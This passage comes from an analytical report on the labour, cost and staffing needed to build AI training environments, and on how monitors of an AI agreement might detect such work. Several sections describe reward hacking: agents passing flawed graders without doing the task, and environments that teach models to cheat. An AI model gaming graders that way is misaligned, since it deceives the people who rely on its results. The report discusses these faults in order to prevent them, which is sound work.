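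The accountant starts by looking for a case that current models get wrong. The professionals who wrote the spreadsheet tasks for *GDP.xlsx* (2026) each began with a piece of their own work that leading models had failed at. An accountant who never uses AI would have to guess where models fail. Barber and Denain heard that knowing the field and being good at prompting matter more for this job than knowing machine learning. One researcher told them that a heavy user of a coding assistant may know the limits of current models better than an AI researcher does.

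An engineer then puts the ledger, the statements and an accounting program into a sandbox that always starts in the same state. The accountant does the job to produce a reference solution, which can take longer than everything else. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tasks in OpenAI's test of office work take a professional seven hours on average and sometimes several weeks. The experts who wrote the tasks based them on real products of their own work, which probably saved some of that time.

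The accountant also writes the rubric, which might require the memo to mention a cheque that someone entered twice. Rubrics can be long. For *OfficeTown* (2026), a set of tasks in simulated organisations, 71 experts reviewed 1,051 candidate tasks with 32,274 criteria, or about 31 per task. If a program can check a result, such as the corrected balance, an engineer writes a test for it. For *TheAgentCompany*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) built a simulated software firm with 175 tasks and asked each task's author for screenshots proving that a correct solution got full marks.

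A second accountant now attempts the task without seeing the answer. *DataSpace* (2026), a test of data analysis, enforced this by hiding the reference result, the query that produced it and other reviewers' answers from each reviewer until they had submitted their own. When reviewers disagreed with the reference, the task was repaired and they checked it again.

A blind attempt takes about as much work as the original solution, so a developer may test only a sample of tasks. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), Mercor experts carried out 96 of the 480 tasks from scratch, working only on tasks that were new to them. They found a minor fault in 10% of those tasks, and the team then checked the remaining tasks for the same faults.

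Next, the developer runs its model on the task many times to measure the pass rate. This takes mostly computer time, but people have to read the failures. If no attempt succeeds, the task may be too hard, or a page of the bank statement may be missing. The accountant can judge the answers, the engineer can see whether the program crashed, and someone who knows the model well can recognise its usual mistakes.

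The team also has to look for reward hacks. If the test checks only the corrected balance, an agent could copy that number from the bank statement without comparing anything. In *OSWorld 2.0*, a test of 108 long computer tasks, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give the example of a grader that checks only the stops on a walking route, so a driving route passes. They searched for such faults by hand, had coding agents try to break the graders, and read the attempts of several leading models. They also looked for correct answers that lost marks over harmless formatting differences.

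Each repair means repeating some of the checks, and many tasks never pass them all. Only 45% of the candidates for *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of work in business software, passed expert review, many of them after two or three rounds. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026), a multilingual coding test, rejected about 25% of the tasks that entered its four layers of review.

### Measured working times

Vendors rarely publish how many hours they spend building tasks, so the best figures come from benchmark makers. A benchmark task has the same parts as a training task. Benchmark makers may check each task more carefully than a company producing 50,000 would, but many set much shorter tasks than a developer would want.

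For *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), 30 graduate students made 300 computer-use tasks in two months. They spent 2,400 hours making the tasks and 400 checking them, or 9.3 hours per task. A person can do one of these tasks in just over three minutes on average, so even very short tasks took more than a working day each to make. These hours may not include the time the team spent writing 18 imitation applications.

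TheAgentCompany took 20 students, engineers and project managers about 3,000 hours over two months, an average of 17 hours per task. Xu and colleagues say some of the more complex tasks took more than 10 hours each, so the average probably includes shared work such as filling the firm's websites with data.

*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) includes a vendor's own time record. The vendor's staff invented computer tasks and recorded themselves doing them, which took 4 hours per recording, and reviewers spent another 3.15 hours on each. These recordings should have been easier to produce than training tasks because they needed no grader. The vendor expected the 850 recordings to take 1,960 hours, but they took 6,077.5, more than three times as long, because the team kept adding rounds of review. A less experienced developer could easily underestimate the time its own project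 will take in the same way.

Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports the highest figure, 40 hours of effort per task for 150 coding tasks. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the tasks, and Cognition's researchers reviewed every one.

The table applies each of these times to 50,000 tasks, counting 1,800 working hours in a year.

| Source of the working time | Hours per item | Person-years for 50,000 | Full-time people for six months |
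|---|---|---|---|
| Lù and colleagues (recordings only) | 7.2 | 200 | 400 |
| Shen and colleagues | 9.3 | 260 | 520 |
| Xu and colleagues | 17 | 480 | 950 |
| Cognition | 40 | 1,110 | 2,220 |

A range of 10 to 20 hours therefore looks reasonable for a mixed collection but too low for one made up of very hard coding tasks.

Patwardhan and colleagues don't publish total hours for GDPval, but their other figures allow a rough estimate for tasks that take a professional a full day. The reference solution takes 7 hours. Each task had five human reviews on average, which would add 5 hours if each took an hour. Allowing 4 hours to write the instruction and rubric brings the total to 16 hours per task. A blind attempt at every task would raise that to 23, while attempting one task in five would raise the average to only 17.4.

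Much longer tasks would lengthen the schedule. If 1% of the collection, or 500 tasks, each took a professional a month (160 hours), one reference solution and one blind attempt per task would take 160,000 hours, or another 89 person-years. That is almost a third of the lower estimate for the whole collection.

### A realistic schedule

The six-month schedule assumes that everyone is trained and working full-time from the first day. If the team grew steadily to full size over the first three months, the work would take seven and a half months. Many experts also keep their regular jobs. If each worked ten hours a week, the developer would need 1,900 to 3,800 of them to finish in six months. OpenAI's Stagecraft project is already about that big.

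A developer that started recruiting only when an agreement took effect would probably need most of a year to build its first collection of environments. One that had already recruited could be much faster.

The developer could not then dismiss everyone, because the tasks would become too easy for its model as it improved. If it replaced the whole set every six months, it would need the same 560 to 1,100 people permanently. To match the largest orders Foody described, 50,000 tasks a month, it would need 3,300 to 6,700 full-time staff. A company could run an operation that large, but it would have more people writing tasks than many AI companies have in total.

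### Engineers and their pay

Engineers who build environments are expensive. Mechanize offers them $300,000 to $400,000 a year plus equity and a bonus, and pays even its recruiters $200,000. Anthropic has advertised an engineering job with a salary starting at $500,000, with experience building environments preferred but not required.

These salaries partly reflect how much one person has to do. According to Mechanize's job advert *Software Engineer*, the engineer thinks of the task, builds the grader, runs leading models on the task, studies their failures and revises it. In programming, the engineer is also the expert, so the developer doesn't need a separate one. At $350,000 a year, 40 hours of this engineer's time costs about $7,800, which helps explain why a few coding tasks sell for far more than the usual price.

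The replicas in the worked budget need engineers too. Nobody has published how long they take to build, but the budget's $18 million for 200 replicas would pay for at most 60 person-years at $300,000 a year, or 360 if the developer hired programmers overseas at, say, $50,000. Coding models have improved since the replica prices became public, so the work should take fewer people now.

Even 100 engineers at $400,000 each would cost $40 million a year, a small sum for a company that spends more than twice that on computing in a day. Finding experienced engineers may be harder than paying for them. Invisible Technologies, which sells environments, estimates that the industry has only a few hundred of them. It gives no source, but the number is plausible, since the small start-ups that Kourabi and Patel counted would together employ a few hundred people.

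Ordinary software engineers can learn the work, and the largest developers employ many of them. Vendors are also trying to do it with fewer people. One start-up, advertising on the site of the investor Y Combinator, is hiring engineers to build AI systems that create and check coding environments, and says demand is "outpacing our capacity to deliver". A large developer could build similar systems with its own, possibly better, models.

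### Managing contractors and checking their work

One founder told Barber and Denain that experts are fairly easy to find, but "managing them and doing quality control is hard". A researcher at a neolab said it was also difficult to find people to oversee the work. Contractors need motivation as well as pay, and the developer has to make sure they are not asking a language model for the answers.

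Checking other people's work took 14% of the working hours in OS-Omni and 44% in the vendor's record for AgentHorizon. At those rates, a developer with 560 to 1,100 people making tasks would need between 80 and 490 of them to check full time.

Even careful checking may not settle whether a person has done a task correctly. Lù and colleagues had to drop 327 of the vendor's 850 recordings as examples of success because reviewers could not resolve their doubts about them, even though professional annotators had made the recordings.

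Some kinds of checking take much longer. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) describes more than 5,000 hours of labelling individual steps in agents' attempts at 305 tasks, or over 16 hours per task. The four rounds of checks on the 369 tasks in the original *OSWorld* (2024) took just over 400 hours, or about one hour per task. A developer can avoid most step-by-step labelling by using a grader that scores only the result, as long as the grader is sound.

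In September 2026, Cox reported that vendors had dismissed several contractors on OpenAI projects for using AI. One contractor said that in a group of thousands, "tons" had been caught. An internal document tells reviewers not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, and not to use AI themselves, even to correct grammar. They must judge from the overall pattern of someone's work. Other contractors said reviewers look for signs such as repeated words, certain punctuation and suspiciously fast work. Reviewers must not tell the people they suspect what gave them away, since that would help those people hide their AI use next time.

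Mercor, one of the vendors involved, said its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it removes anyone it catches. Nobody has published how many people it has removed or how many it has missed. Since these contractors mostly rated answers, their dismissals don't directly measure how common the problem is among people who write environment tasks.

An accountant who secretly gets the reference solution from a model would do particular damage, because any mistake in it becomes part of the grader, and training then rewards other models for repeating it. The developer would also be paying professional rates for knowledge that its model may already have.

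Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about choosing ratings at random or deliberately picking the worst answers. Developers can detect this more easily in expert tasks than in ratings, because a second accountant can check the ledger and show that the first one's balance is wrong, whereas two honest people may disagree about which of two chatbot answers is better.

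A developer that hired contractors directly would still have these problems. The main advantage would be that its own researchers could see a bad batch early, without waiting for a vendor to deliver it. But it would need reviewers from every profession, because its programmers can't tell whether an insurance adjuster's work is careless.

Vendors can also staff a project faster because they already have vetted people. For GDPval, each expert needed at least four years' experience and had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. A developer starting alone would have to vet and train hundreds or thousands of people this way before it got many usable tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues thank "our vendor partners" for their help with GDPval, which weakens its 1,320 tasks as evidence of what OpenAI could do without vendors.

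### Whether one company can cover enough professions

Invisible Technologies argues that no developer can cover a broad range of fields by hiring. It concedes that labs can make their own coding and mathematics environments, because their engineers already know those subjects. In other fields, someone has to define a correct result, know where experienced people disagree, and stay involved while the developer adjusts the grader. Very few people are both machine-learning engineers and, for example, senior fund accountants.

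The company has an obvious interest in this conclusion. Its software asks professionals structured questions about their work and turns the answers into an environment, so they don't need to know machine learning. A developer could build similar software and hire the professionals directly. Labs need outside experts because few people know both machine learning and the profession in question, but that doesn't mean labs have to hire those experts through a vendor.

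A developer would also need fairly few people in each profession. If it divided its 560 to 1,100 full-time workers equally among GDPval's 44 occupations, it would have 13 to 25 in each. A large company can find 25 accountants, but it would be harder to run 44 such groups at once, each with someone senior enough to recognise bad work.

Some tasks need less professional experience than Invisible Technologies suggests. About 90% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0 came from a small group that Yuan and colleagues had trained. They learned each field from video tutorials, official documentation and the software itself, then took ideas from online discussions and their own jobs. Interviews with practitioners produced good tasks but cost too much to use widely.

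The resulting tasks cover seven broad areas, including engineering, finance and creative work. Many involve procedures that an outsider can learn, such as filing an expense claim or applying for a visa. Graders for these procedures can mostly check facts, and AI judgement accounts for only 11.53% of the total score in OSWorld 2.0. The same method would work less well for a memo on whether a client should settle a lawsuit, because a tutorial can explain the format but the memo's value depends on the lawyer's judgement.

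AI can also do some of the writing, as it did for Pan and colleagues' office tasks. Training on those tasks helped their small model much more on GDPval than on OfficeQA, which tests finding and using information in documents. Its OfficeQA score rose from 2.2% to only 14.8%. The tasks are clearly useful for training, but a small model's results don't show whether the method could replace experts for a leading model.

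Yuan and colleagues had less success when they asked a language model to propose tasks. The model invented unrealistic files, joined unrelated steps and overlooked other valid solutions, which left openings for reward hacking. They published this in June 2026, and newer models may do better.

For now, experts seem most useful as reviewers of work that AI has drafted. For *PhysicianBench* (2026), 11 clinicians checked tasks generated from real cases that specialists had already answered. When a clinician pointed out a fault, an AI agent proposed a correction, which the clinician could approve or reject. Using answered cases saved the clinicians from writing the medical answers, but an AI company would have to get such cases from a hospital.

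AI can help with checking too. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), professionals drafted the tasks, and an AI agent audited each one and attempted it from start to finish. Only tasks that passed went to two human reviewers, who both had to accept them. Terminal-Bench-LILT also used AI agents to reduce reviewing time, but doesn't say by how much.

AI drafts could save a lot of labor, depending on their quality. If AI wrote all 50,000 tasks and people spent only the 3.15 hours on each that reviewers spent on AgentHorizon's recordings, the developer would need about 175 full-time people for six months. If only 45% of the drafts survived, as in SaaS-Bench, and rejected drafts took as long to review, it would need about 390. That is still fewer than the 560 to 1,100 in the original schedule, but many of them would have to be professionals because they would be judging the work.

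A developer may also need to cover only some professions. It could start with finance, law and customer service, which would cut the number of groups it had to manage, and add others later. Some skills carry over between fields, such as searching documents, using a spreadsheet and checking one's own work. The similarity experiment by Song and colleagues also suggests this, though it tested generated tool environments rather than professional judgement.

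If skills carry over well between professions, a developer could train a fairly general agent with experts from perhaps ten of them, and the coverage argument would be much weaker. If they do not, the agent would be good at those ten jobs and unreliable at others, which is closer to the narrow systems that an agreement would allow. Nobody has published a test of this with professional tasks and a leading model, so a monitor should not assume that a developer recruiting in only a few professions is building a narrow system.

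## How a state's position differs from a company's

A government already employs many kinds of workers that an AI company would have to recruit, such as tax inspectors, nurses, court clerks and engineers. It could assign hundreds of them to write tasks without advertising a job or calling a vendor. It would probably find it harder to get engineers who can turn those tasks into sound environments. The most detailed evidence on this comes from China, but it concerns companies buying for commercial reasons, so any conclusion about a secret state programme is an inference.

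### Staff, software and records

Handshake, the vendor that runs OpenAI's Stagecraft project, employs about 800 full-time experts, according to 虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article in the Chinese business press. A ministry could match that number by reassigning 800 officials. At 10 to 20 hours per task, they would produce 36,000 to 72,000 tasks in six months.

That may not be enough for a general agent. One Chinese training team told 硅星人 that 10,000 to 100,000 good items of data can make a model quite capable in a specialised field. If each field needs 10,000 items, the officials' tasks would cover three to seven fields, but if each needs 100,000, they would cover less than one. Covering dozens of fields might take several thousand people, and a large government could spare that many more easily than a company could hire them.

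A state also has real software and real records. A tax authority that wants to train an agent to examine company returns already runs the software its inspectors use. It also holds thousands of closed cases with the documents, the letters and the final decision, which can serve as a reference solution. For medical tasks like those in PhysicianBench, a government with public hospitals could order the release of cases that specialists had already answered.

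Companies have to work to get this kind of material. 硅星人 reports that Anthropic sends engineers into businesses to map their procedures and install its systems, and that it has had to approach financial institutions one at a time because they are reluctant to open their operations. The Chinese supplier Humanlaya looks for the records of bankrupt companies that had about 100 employees at their peak, then has to reconstruct how the emails, chats and support tickets fitted together. A ministry has more records than these companies did, and its records are still in order.

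A state's records still need work before they can be used as tasks. A tax file shows that an inspector accepted one deduction and rejected another, but often not why. 硅星人 makes this point about business records generally, and says suppliers still need people to fill in the reasons. Officials would have to write rubrics, and engineers would have to build a copy of the tax program that resets after every rollout. Governments also do little advertising, retailing or investment banking. A country with large state-owned companies can fill some of these gaps, since a state bank employs analysts and an energy company employs salespeople.

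A state can enforce secrecy more easily than a company, which can sue a contractor who talks. A government can prosecute an official for talking, and it can order soldiers to take part.

### Engineers, pay and clearance

Companies such as Mechanize pay environment engineers far more than civil-service pay scales normally allow. A government can make exceptions or borrow engineers from a company, but an engineer who has never worked with a leading model may not know where it fails or how it cheats.

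Chinese hiring suggests that a state would not need many experienced staff. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) found that technical jobs at Chinese developers required 1.6 years' experience on average, compared with 5.5 at American ones. Part of the gap comes from counting campus recruitment as zero years, and the Chinese average is 3.4 among adverts that state a figure. Students make up a large share of the core contributors at the leading Chinese developers, according to Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, an American researcher's account of visiting them in spring 2026. But those students work beside people who have already trained large models. A new government team would have fewer experienced colleagues to learn from, and perhaps no strong model of its own to test tasks on.

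Security clearances would use up some of the time the state saved on recruitment, especially if every engineer and task writer needed one. Secrecy could also lower quality. If each team could see only its own environments, no team could audit the whole collection the way General Reasoning did, and staff would find it harder to notice that the same kind of leak affected every environment.

Government evaluators offer some evidence of what public bodies can do. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, tests AI agents' hacking ability in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. A range needs much of what a training environment does, including a fixed starting state and a goal that software can check. But evaluators need far fewer scenarios than developers need tasks, and cybersecurity is only one field. A government can also pay security firms to build a range, so owning one is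 weak evidence that its civil servants could build thousands of environments alone.

The American government has hired some of the vendors that AI developers use. Surge has held small contracts with the US Army and Air Force, and Mercor reportedly won a federal contract in July 2026, according to 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Post story. None of these contracts is known to involve environments, but they show that even a government with millions of employees uses vendors.

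A state may be able to keep buying from vendors and still hide its purchases. It can classify a contract and bind the vendor's staff to secrecy, which a private customer cannot do. A foreign inspector would then learn nothing from the vendor unless the agreement gave inspectors access to classified contracts.

### What Chinese developers buy from American vendors

The Forbes estimate that China's six largest developers spend about $500 million a year with American data firms came from two entrepreneurs in the business, who told Forbes they got it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, according to EconoTimes. Those executives should know their own companies' spending but would have had to guess at their competitors'.

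Published sales figures for individual vendors account for only a small part of the $500 million estimate. Roko's Basilisk's *The $500M Side Door*, a newsletter that retells the Forbes article, puts AfterQuery's recurring revenue from Chinese customers at $50 million or more and says Mercor earned about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese developers. Judging by Mercor's first-half revenue, that is roughly $6 million a quarter, or $25 million a year. Together, the two firms would account for about $75 million, or 15% of the estimate. The remaining $425 million would have to come from sales by Surge, Turing and others.

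虎嗅网 gives a much lower estimate of the market, putting China's core budget for advanced training data at a little over 1 billion to 2 billion yuan (roughly $150 million to $290 million). That is less than Forbes's estimate for purchases from American firms alone. At least one of the estimates is wrong unless the Chinese figure leaves out routine labelling or foreign purchases.

There is less evidence about environments specifically. EconoTimes reports that on November 11, 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk linked nine American companies to work for Chinese developers. The evidence varied by company and did not establish that all nine sold environments. The most specific finding was that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba.

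| Reported purchase | Basis | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Six developers spend $500 million a year with American firms | Two entrepreneurs, citing executives at two of the buyers | How much goes on environments |
| Alibaba bought coding environments from Mercor | Data that ChinaTalk reviewed | The price, and which models used them |
| AfterQuery earns at least $50 million from Chinese customers | Forbes, as retold by Roko's Basilisk | What it sold |
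| Moonshot and Z.ai bought environments from Surge | The belief of Kourabi and Patel | Whether any document confirms it |

Kourabi and Patel think Surge's environments greatly improved both developers' models, but a data supplier has since told 硅星人 that Moonshot rarely buys from outside. Both could be right if Moonshot made a few important purchases and then relied on its own staff, or if the supplier knew only about the Chinese market. Neither account is strong enough to show how much Moonshot depended on vendors.

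Mercor has published a result that makes such an effect plausible. EconoTimes reports that Mercor's specialists prepared 1,928 tasks and used them to train Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. The model's first-attempt success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. At the usual prices, the training tasks would cost between about $390,000 and $3.9 million. However, Mercor was advertising its own product, and its guide does not identify Alibaba as a buyer.

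### Why they buy despite cheaper labour

Chinese developers can hire professionals cheaply. Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Siriser and ByteDance's Xpert, platforms that recruit experts directly, pay 100 to 500 yuan (about $15 to $74) for a task that can take hours. Tasks include assessing a company's profitability, drafting legal advice and writing a judgment. American vendors usually charge at least $200 per task. That price also covers engineering and checking, so the gap in total cost is smaller than the gap between these prices. Even so, Chinese developers are unlikely to buy abroad mainly to save money.

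The buyers also seem to have the necessary skills, at least in programming. Alibaba has plenty of software engineers and its own labelling staff, and coding environments are the easiest kind to build in-house. At a conference in Seoul, Tencent asked for data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems, according to Roko's Basilisk. Tencent might need outside bankers for the finance data, but its own engineers should know a lot about the other two subjects.

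Speed better explains why a Chinese customer would buy from American vendors. These vendors develop a method of writing tasks and rubrics on a custom project for one developer, then use it to make a standard set for several buyers. Roko's Basilisk argues that a Chinese customer can therefore skip months of trial and error. The customer gets the result of an American developer's long arguments about what good work looks like, which hiring more accountants would not by itself provide.

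Quality probably matters too. The Chinese developers that Interconnects visited said that domestic data was relatively bad and that it was often better to build environments or data themselves, and their researchers spent a lot of time doing so. 硅星人 reports that nine in ten DeepSeek researchers work on data, according to people familiar with the company, and that Chinese teams may label data while they wait for computing time. These developers could evidently build environments, but doing so took time that their researchers could have spent on other research.

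By November, even developers that usually build in-house were buying more. The same data supplier told 硅星人 that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had increased their outside purchases in 2026, that DeepSeek had created jobs for data buyers, and that MiniMax had recently started setting up a purchasing process. A supplier has a reason to overstate demand, but DeepSeek probably wouldn't create those jobs unless it intended to buy.

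These purchases suggest that building environments in-house takes months longer and produces somewhat worse ones, which matters a great deal in a commercial race. A government prepared to wait an extra year might accept the delay and the lower quality, so a monitor should not treat the purchases as proof that Chinese developers need American vendors.

### China's own suppliers

Chinese investors are now funding a domestic alternative. In September 2026, UniPat, which is less than a year old, was reportedly discussing raising about $300 million at a $2.5 billion valuation. According to 硅星人, Alibaba was rumoured to be leading the round, with Tencent and Sequoia China also taking part. UniPat's founder had trained models and prepared training material for Alibaba's Qwen. The company made SaaS-Bench, in which agents carry out 106 tasks in 23 business programs, so it can evidently do more than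 label text. Copula Lab, another new firm that came out of MiniMax, is developing long tasks in Chinese finance.

These valuations reflect investors' hopes more than present output. One Chinese supplier reached a valuation of $1 billion on only $30 million of orders, according to The Information's *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*. At $1,000 a task, $30 million would pay for 30,000 tasks, fewer than Mercor might deliver to a single large customer in a month.

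Quality is also a problem. 虎嗅网 describes a 5-million-yuan order (about $735,000) that passed through so many subcontractors that the price per item fell to 1.5 to 3 yuan (22 to 44 cents). Workers labelled the first 5% carefully and padded out the rest. In *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, CMLKevin and Sun (2026) say domestic vendors supply leading Chinese developers with unreliable environments that teach models to cheat. They have an interest in the problem because they propose to audit those environments, but their account agrees with what developers told Interconnects. They add that developers assign too few people to finding these faults because project leaders want senior researchers to work on making models more capable.

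The Chinese government is publicly encouraging the trade. Novaknown reports that in June 2026 its National Data Administration called for industry experts to take a larger part in preparing training data, including data for reinforcement learning. According to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a draft policy also aims to increase the amount and quality of training data in various industries. These policies could give a future state programme more trained task writers and better suppliers, but openly supporting an industry is very different from running a secret project.

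Visitors have seen little sign of direct state control. Interconnects found that the government helps developers, though it is unclear how much, and saw no sign that national leaders influenced technical decisions. Developers also have commercial links with the state. Z.ai's job adverts name government institutions and state-owned companies as target customers, and 73.7% of its 2025 revenue came from running models on customers' own computers, Wu and colleagues report. Such work could show Z.ai's engineers how public offices operate, which would help them write reinforcement-learning tasks, but it is unknown whether Z.ai uses it that way.

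A state could also steal environments instead of making them. Kannegieter writes in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that hackers allegedly offered data stolen from Mercor for $1 million, without exclusive rights, while Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. Outsiders don't know how much training material the data contained, but a complete set of environments would save the thief months of work.

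As Chinese suppliers improve, American officials will probably see less of what Chinese developers are training. Sales by Mercor or Surge leave records in the United States that a court or regulator can demand, while sales by UniPat leave records only in China. The ban on American sales that Dagher proposes would speed up this change, and pressure from politicians might too. The Republican congressman Michael McCaul, for example, wants vendors to choose between government contracts and Chinese customers on the Pentagon's list of companies it links to China's military. Either measure might slow Chinese developers for a while, but it would remove the purchases that an American monitor is best placed to see. If orders from China then stopped, the monitor could not tell whether a developer had given up training general agents or had found another supplier.

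## What hiring, data acquisition and staff reveal

A developer that stops ordering environments from vendors still has to hire people and find software and records to copy. Outsiders can see some of this, but companies with permitted products do many of the same things, so each sign is weaker evidence than a vendor's order records. The developer's own workers know more, and building in-house greatly increases the number of these workers.

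### Job adverts

AI companies openly advertise for people to build environments. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Universes* advert describes a team that trains models on long agent tasks in "ultra-realistic settings", where the models must cope with interruptions and unclear instructions. xAI's *Member of Technical Staff* advert lists "building environments for AI agents" as part of the work. These adverts are good evidence that a company trains agents, but most don't show how general those agents are.

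Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Code RL (Reinforcement Learning)* (2026), for example, advertises for an engineer to design coding tasks and graders, which a company selling a permitted coding assistant would also need. The advert links to related vacancies in cybersecurity, code for AI chips and the Universes team, so readers can infer part of how Anthropic divides the work. *Research Engineer, Environment Scaling*, also from Anthropic, would interest a monitor more, because that team extends the company's models to new fields and prefers candidates who know those fields.

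Job adverts for professionals are better evidence of the range of occupations a lab is covering. xAI's *Occupational Math Tutor* role pays $45 to $75 an hour in the United States for tasks on insurance premiums, stock control, payroll, loan schedules, health statistics and electrical loads. Suitable applicants include accountants, surveyors and master electricians. This one advert would show a monitor a wider range of occupations than a small vendor could see in its own orders.

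But a chatbot that only answers questions also has to get tax calculations right. The tutors write step-by-step solutions and check the model's answers, and the advert doesn't mention agents. The range is more suspicious when the same company is hiring environment engineers, as xAI has done, though the two groups might work on separate products.

Some adverts are aimed directly at a profession. xAI's *AI Tutor*, a full-time job for a finance specialist, appeared on the careers site of ACAMS, an association of anti-money-laundering specialists. Job trackers also record when adverts were online, which would help a monitor date a recruitment drive. Jobera first recorded xAI's *Occupational Math Tutor* (2026) on March 26 and last recorded it on April 19. However, Jobera describes the employer as a 30-person firm founded in 2014, so it has evidently mixed up xAI with another company. A monitor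 who collected such records automatically would have to check them.

### Contractors' talk and leaks to journalists

Contractors discuss their work online, usually without naming the client. One commenter on an AI forum suggested using these discussions to find out what labs are doing. The commenter follows a Reddit page about Mercor and had seen reports of a pay cut of about 35% for "generalists", workers without a professional speciality. A month earlier, xAI had dismissed many generalists and replaced them with specialists. The commenter argued that if expert work then shrank at several unconnected vendors at once, a lab's models might have learned to write and grade their own training tasks.

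The commenter also listed less dramatic explanations. The labs might be short of money, generated data might have become good enough, or expert data might not have helped much. Under an agreement, a monitor would have to consider two more: developers might be obeying the limit, or they might have moved the work in-house. The last explanation would be more likely if developers were also hiring more professionals directly at the same time. So far, Mercor's rising sales suggest that no such fall has happened.

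Forum talk is also vague because confidentiality agreements stop contractors from giving details. Journalists can get better evidence because sources may give them documents. In September 2026, 404 Media revealed OpenAI's Project Lily, in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the answers. The story relied on internal documents and one person who did the work. A week later, 404 Media's Cox had documents from other OpenAI projects and had spoken to three more contractors, who were not permitted to talk to the press.

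One worker with documents can therefore expose a project with hundreds of workers. But these stories were about rating chatbot answers, and they interested readers because they involved privacy and the irony of contractors using AI to train AI. A list of bookkeeping tasks would interest readers much less, at least until there was an agreement and the list was evidence of a breach. A monitor can't easily question a journalist's anonymous source, so the documents would be more useful for monitoring than the quotations.

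### Buying code and copying software

Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers acquire defunct start-ups for their code, but they name no examples. The trade in failed companies' records is better documented. SimpleClosure, a firm that helps start-ups shut down, has launched a marketplace called Asset Hub for their code, emails and Slack archives. According to Futurism's *Whale Fall*, the firm processed nearly 100 deals in a year and recovered more than $1 million for founders. That averages a little over $10,000 per deal, which would be too small to notice in a large developer's published accounts. Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives* reports prices as high as $100,000 for some archives.

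A developer that buys a company's archives still leaves evidence of the purchase, but with a different seller than an environment vendor. The company's founders and the middleman know about the sale, and former employees may hear of it. beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data* reports that SimpleClosure removes personal information from the archives before selling them. SimpleClosure therefore presumably knows what each archive contains, and an inspector could ask it for the same kind of records they would request from an environment vendor.

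The kind of data a buyer acquires is also evidence of what it is building. A buyer that takes only code could be building a permitted coding assistant. Code together with emails and chat messages is more useful for building a simulated office, such as Roots, a mock holding company where agents practise financial services and calendar management. However, the buyer might only want to train a chatbot to summarise long email threads.

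Microsoft, Meta and xAI get training data from their own employees, according to Holmes and Mann in *How Microsoft, Meta, xAI Get AI Training Data From Their Employees*. No outside seller learns of this, but employees outside the AI teams may find out that their company is training models on their kind of work.

To copy a program, builders usually need access to the original. Kourabi and Patel mention environments for chip design, accounting and electronic health records. Almost every company has a reason to license accounting software, but an AI company has little ordinary use for a hospital's record system, so the system's maker might notice the order. The order could also be innocent, since the AI company may need an account to test an assistant that is permitted to connect to the program.

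A software company can also see an account opening far more pages than a normal user would. Google's limits on scraping Gmail are the closest documented case. Google would still have to distinguish replica builders from security researchers, search companies and agents acting for real customers. No software company is publicly known to have used its licence or traffic records to identify what a particular developer was training.

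### Downloads and publications

The operator of a site that hosts open-source task sets may know which accounts or networks downloaded them, but the files are useful for both training and testing, so a download alone doesn't show which was intended. For example, the typical problems listed in the xAI engineering advert include adding a newly released public test to the company's internal system so that researchers can follow their models' scores. University researchers also download such tests.

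Developers' own publications are much more informative, as long as they continue. General Reasoning published the number of environments and tasks it used in each of eight sectors, which is almost exactly what a monitor would want to know. DeepSeek disclosed how many coding tasks it took from GitHub. A company in breach of an agreement would be unlikely to publish such figures. If a developer stopped publishing them, a monitor would have a reason to ask why, but companies also stop publishing to keep their methods from competitors.

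Technical papers also name the people who worked on a model. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) counted the contributors listed for three older models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The counts are not strictly comparable and probably leave out many data-centre and product staff, but the lists still give an inspector a first set of people to interview. Baker and colleagues also suggest using publications and social media to check whether a company has sent the right employees.

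### More people who know

When a developer stops using vendors, a monitor loses an outside source of evidence that keeps unusually good records. An inspector with legal authority over the vendor could demand those records without the developer's help, whereas evidence from employees depends on someone volunteering it or on the developer allowing interviews.

But there are many more employees. The 560 to 1,100 full-time people who would make a first collection of tasks are two to four times as many as the contributors OpenAI listed for GPT-4. If *N* people know about a breach, and each has the same independent chance *p* of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does so is

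*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

| People who know | If each has a 0.1% chance of reporting | If each has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8, the number of authors of the Avalon-M1 paper | 0.8% | 8% |
| 44, one head for each occupation in GDPval | 4% | 36% |
| 175, reviewing tasks that AI has drafted | 16% | 83% |
| 560, the lower staffing estimate | 43% | 99.6% |
| 1,100, the higher estimate | 67% | over 99.9% |

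Nobody has measured *p* for AI workers. The formula also overstates the monitor's chances, because colleagues share loyalties and fear the same penalties, so if one stays silent the others probably will too. It still shows why a monitor should care how many people understand the project, as well as how many work on it.

Many of them would see only part of the collection. An insurance adjuster the developer hires directly may not know whether the company also has nursing and legal tasks, or whether her work trains an agent or tests a chatbot. If only the heads of the professional groups know how broad the collection is, the row for 44 people is a better guide than the row for 560.

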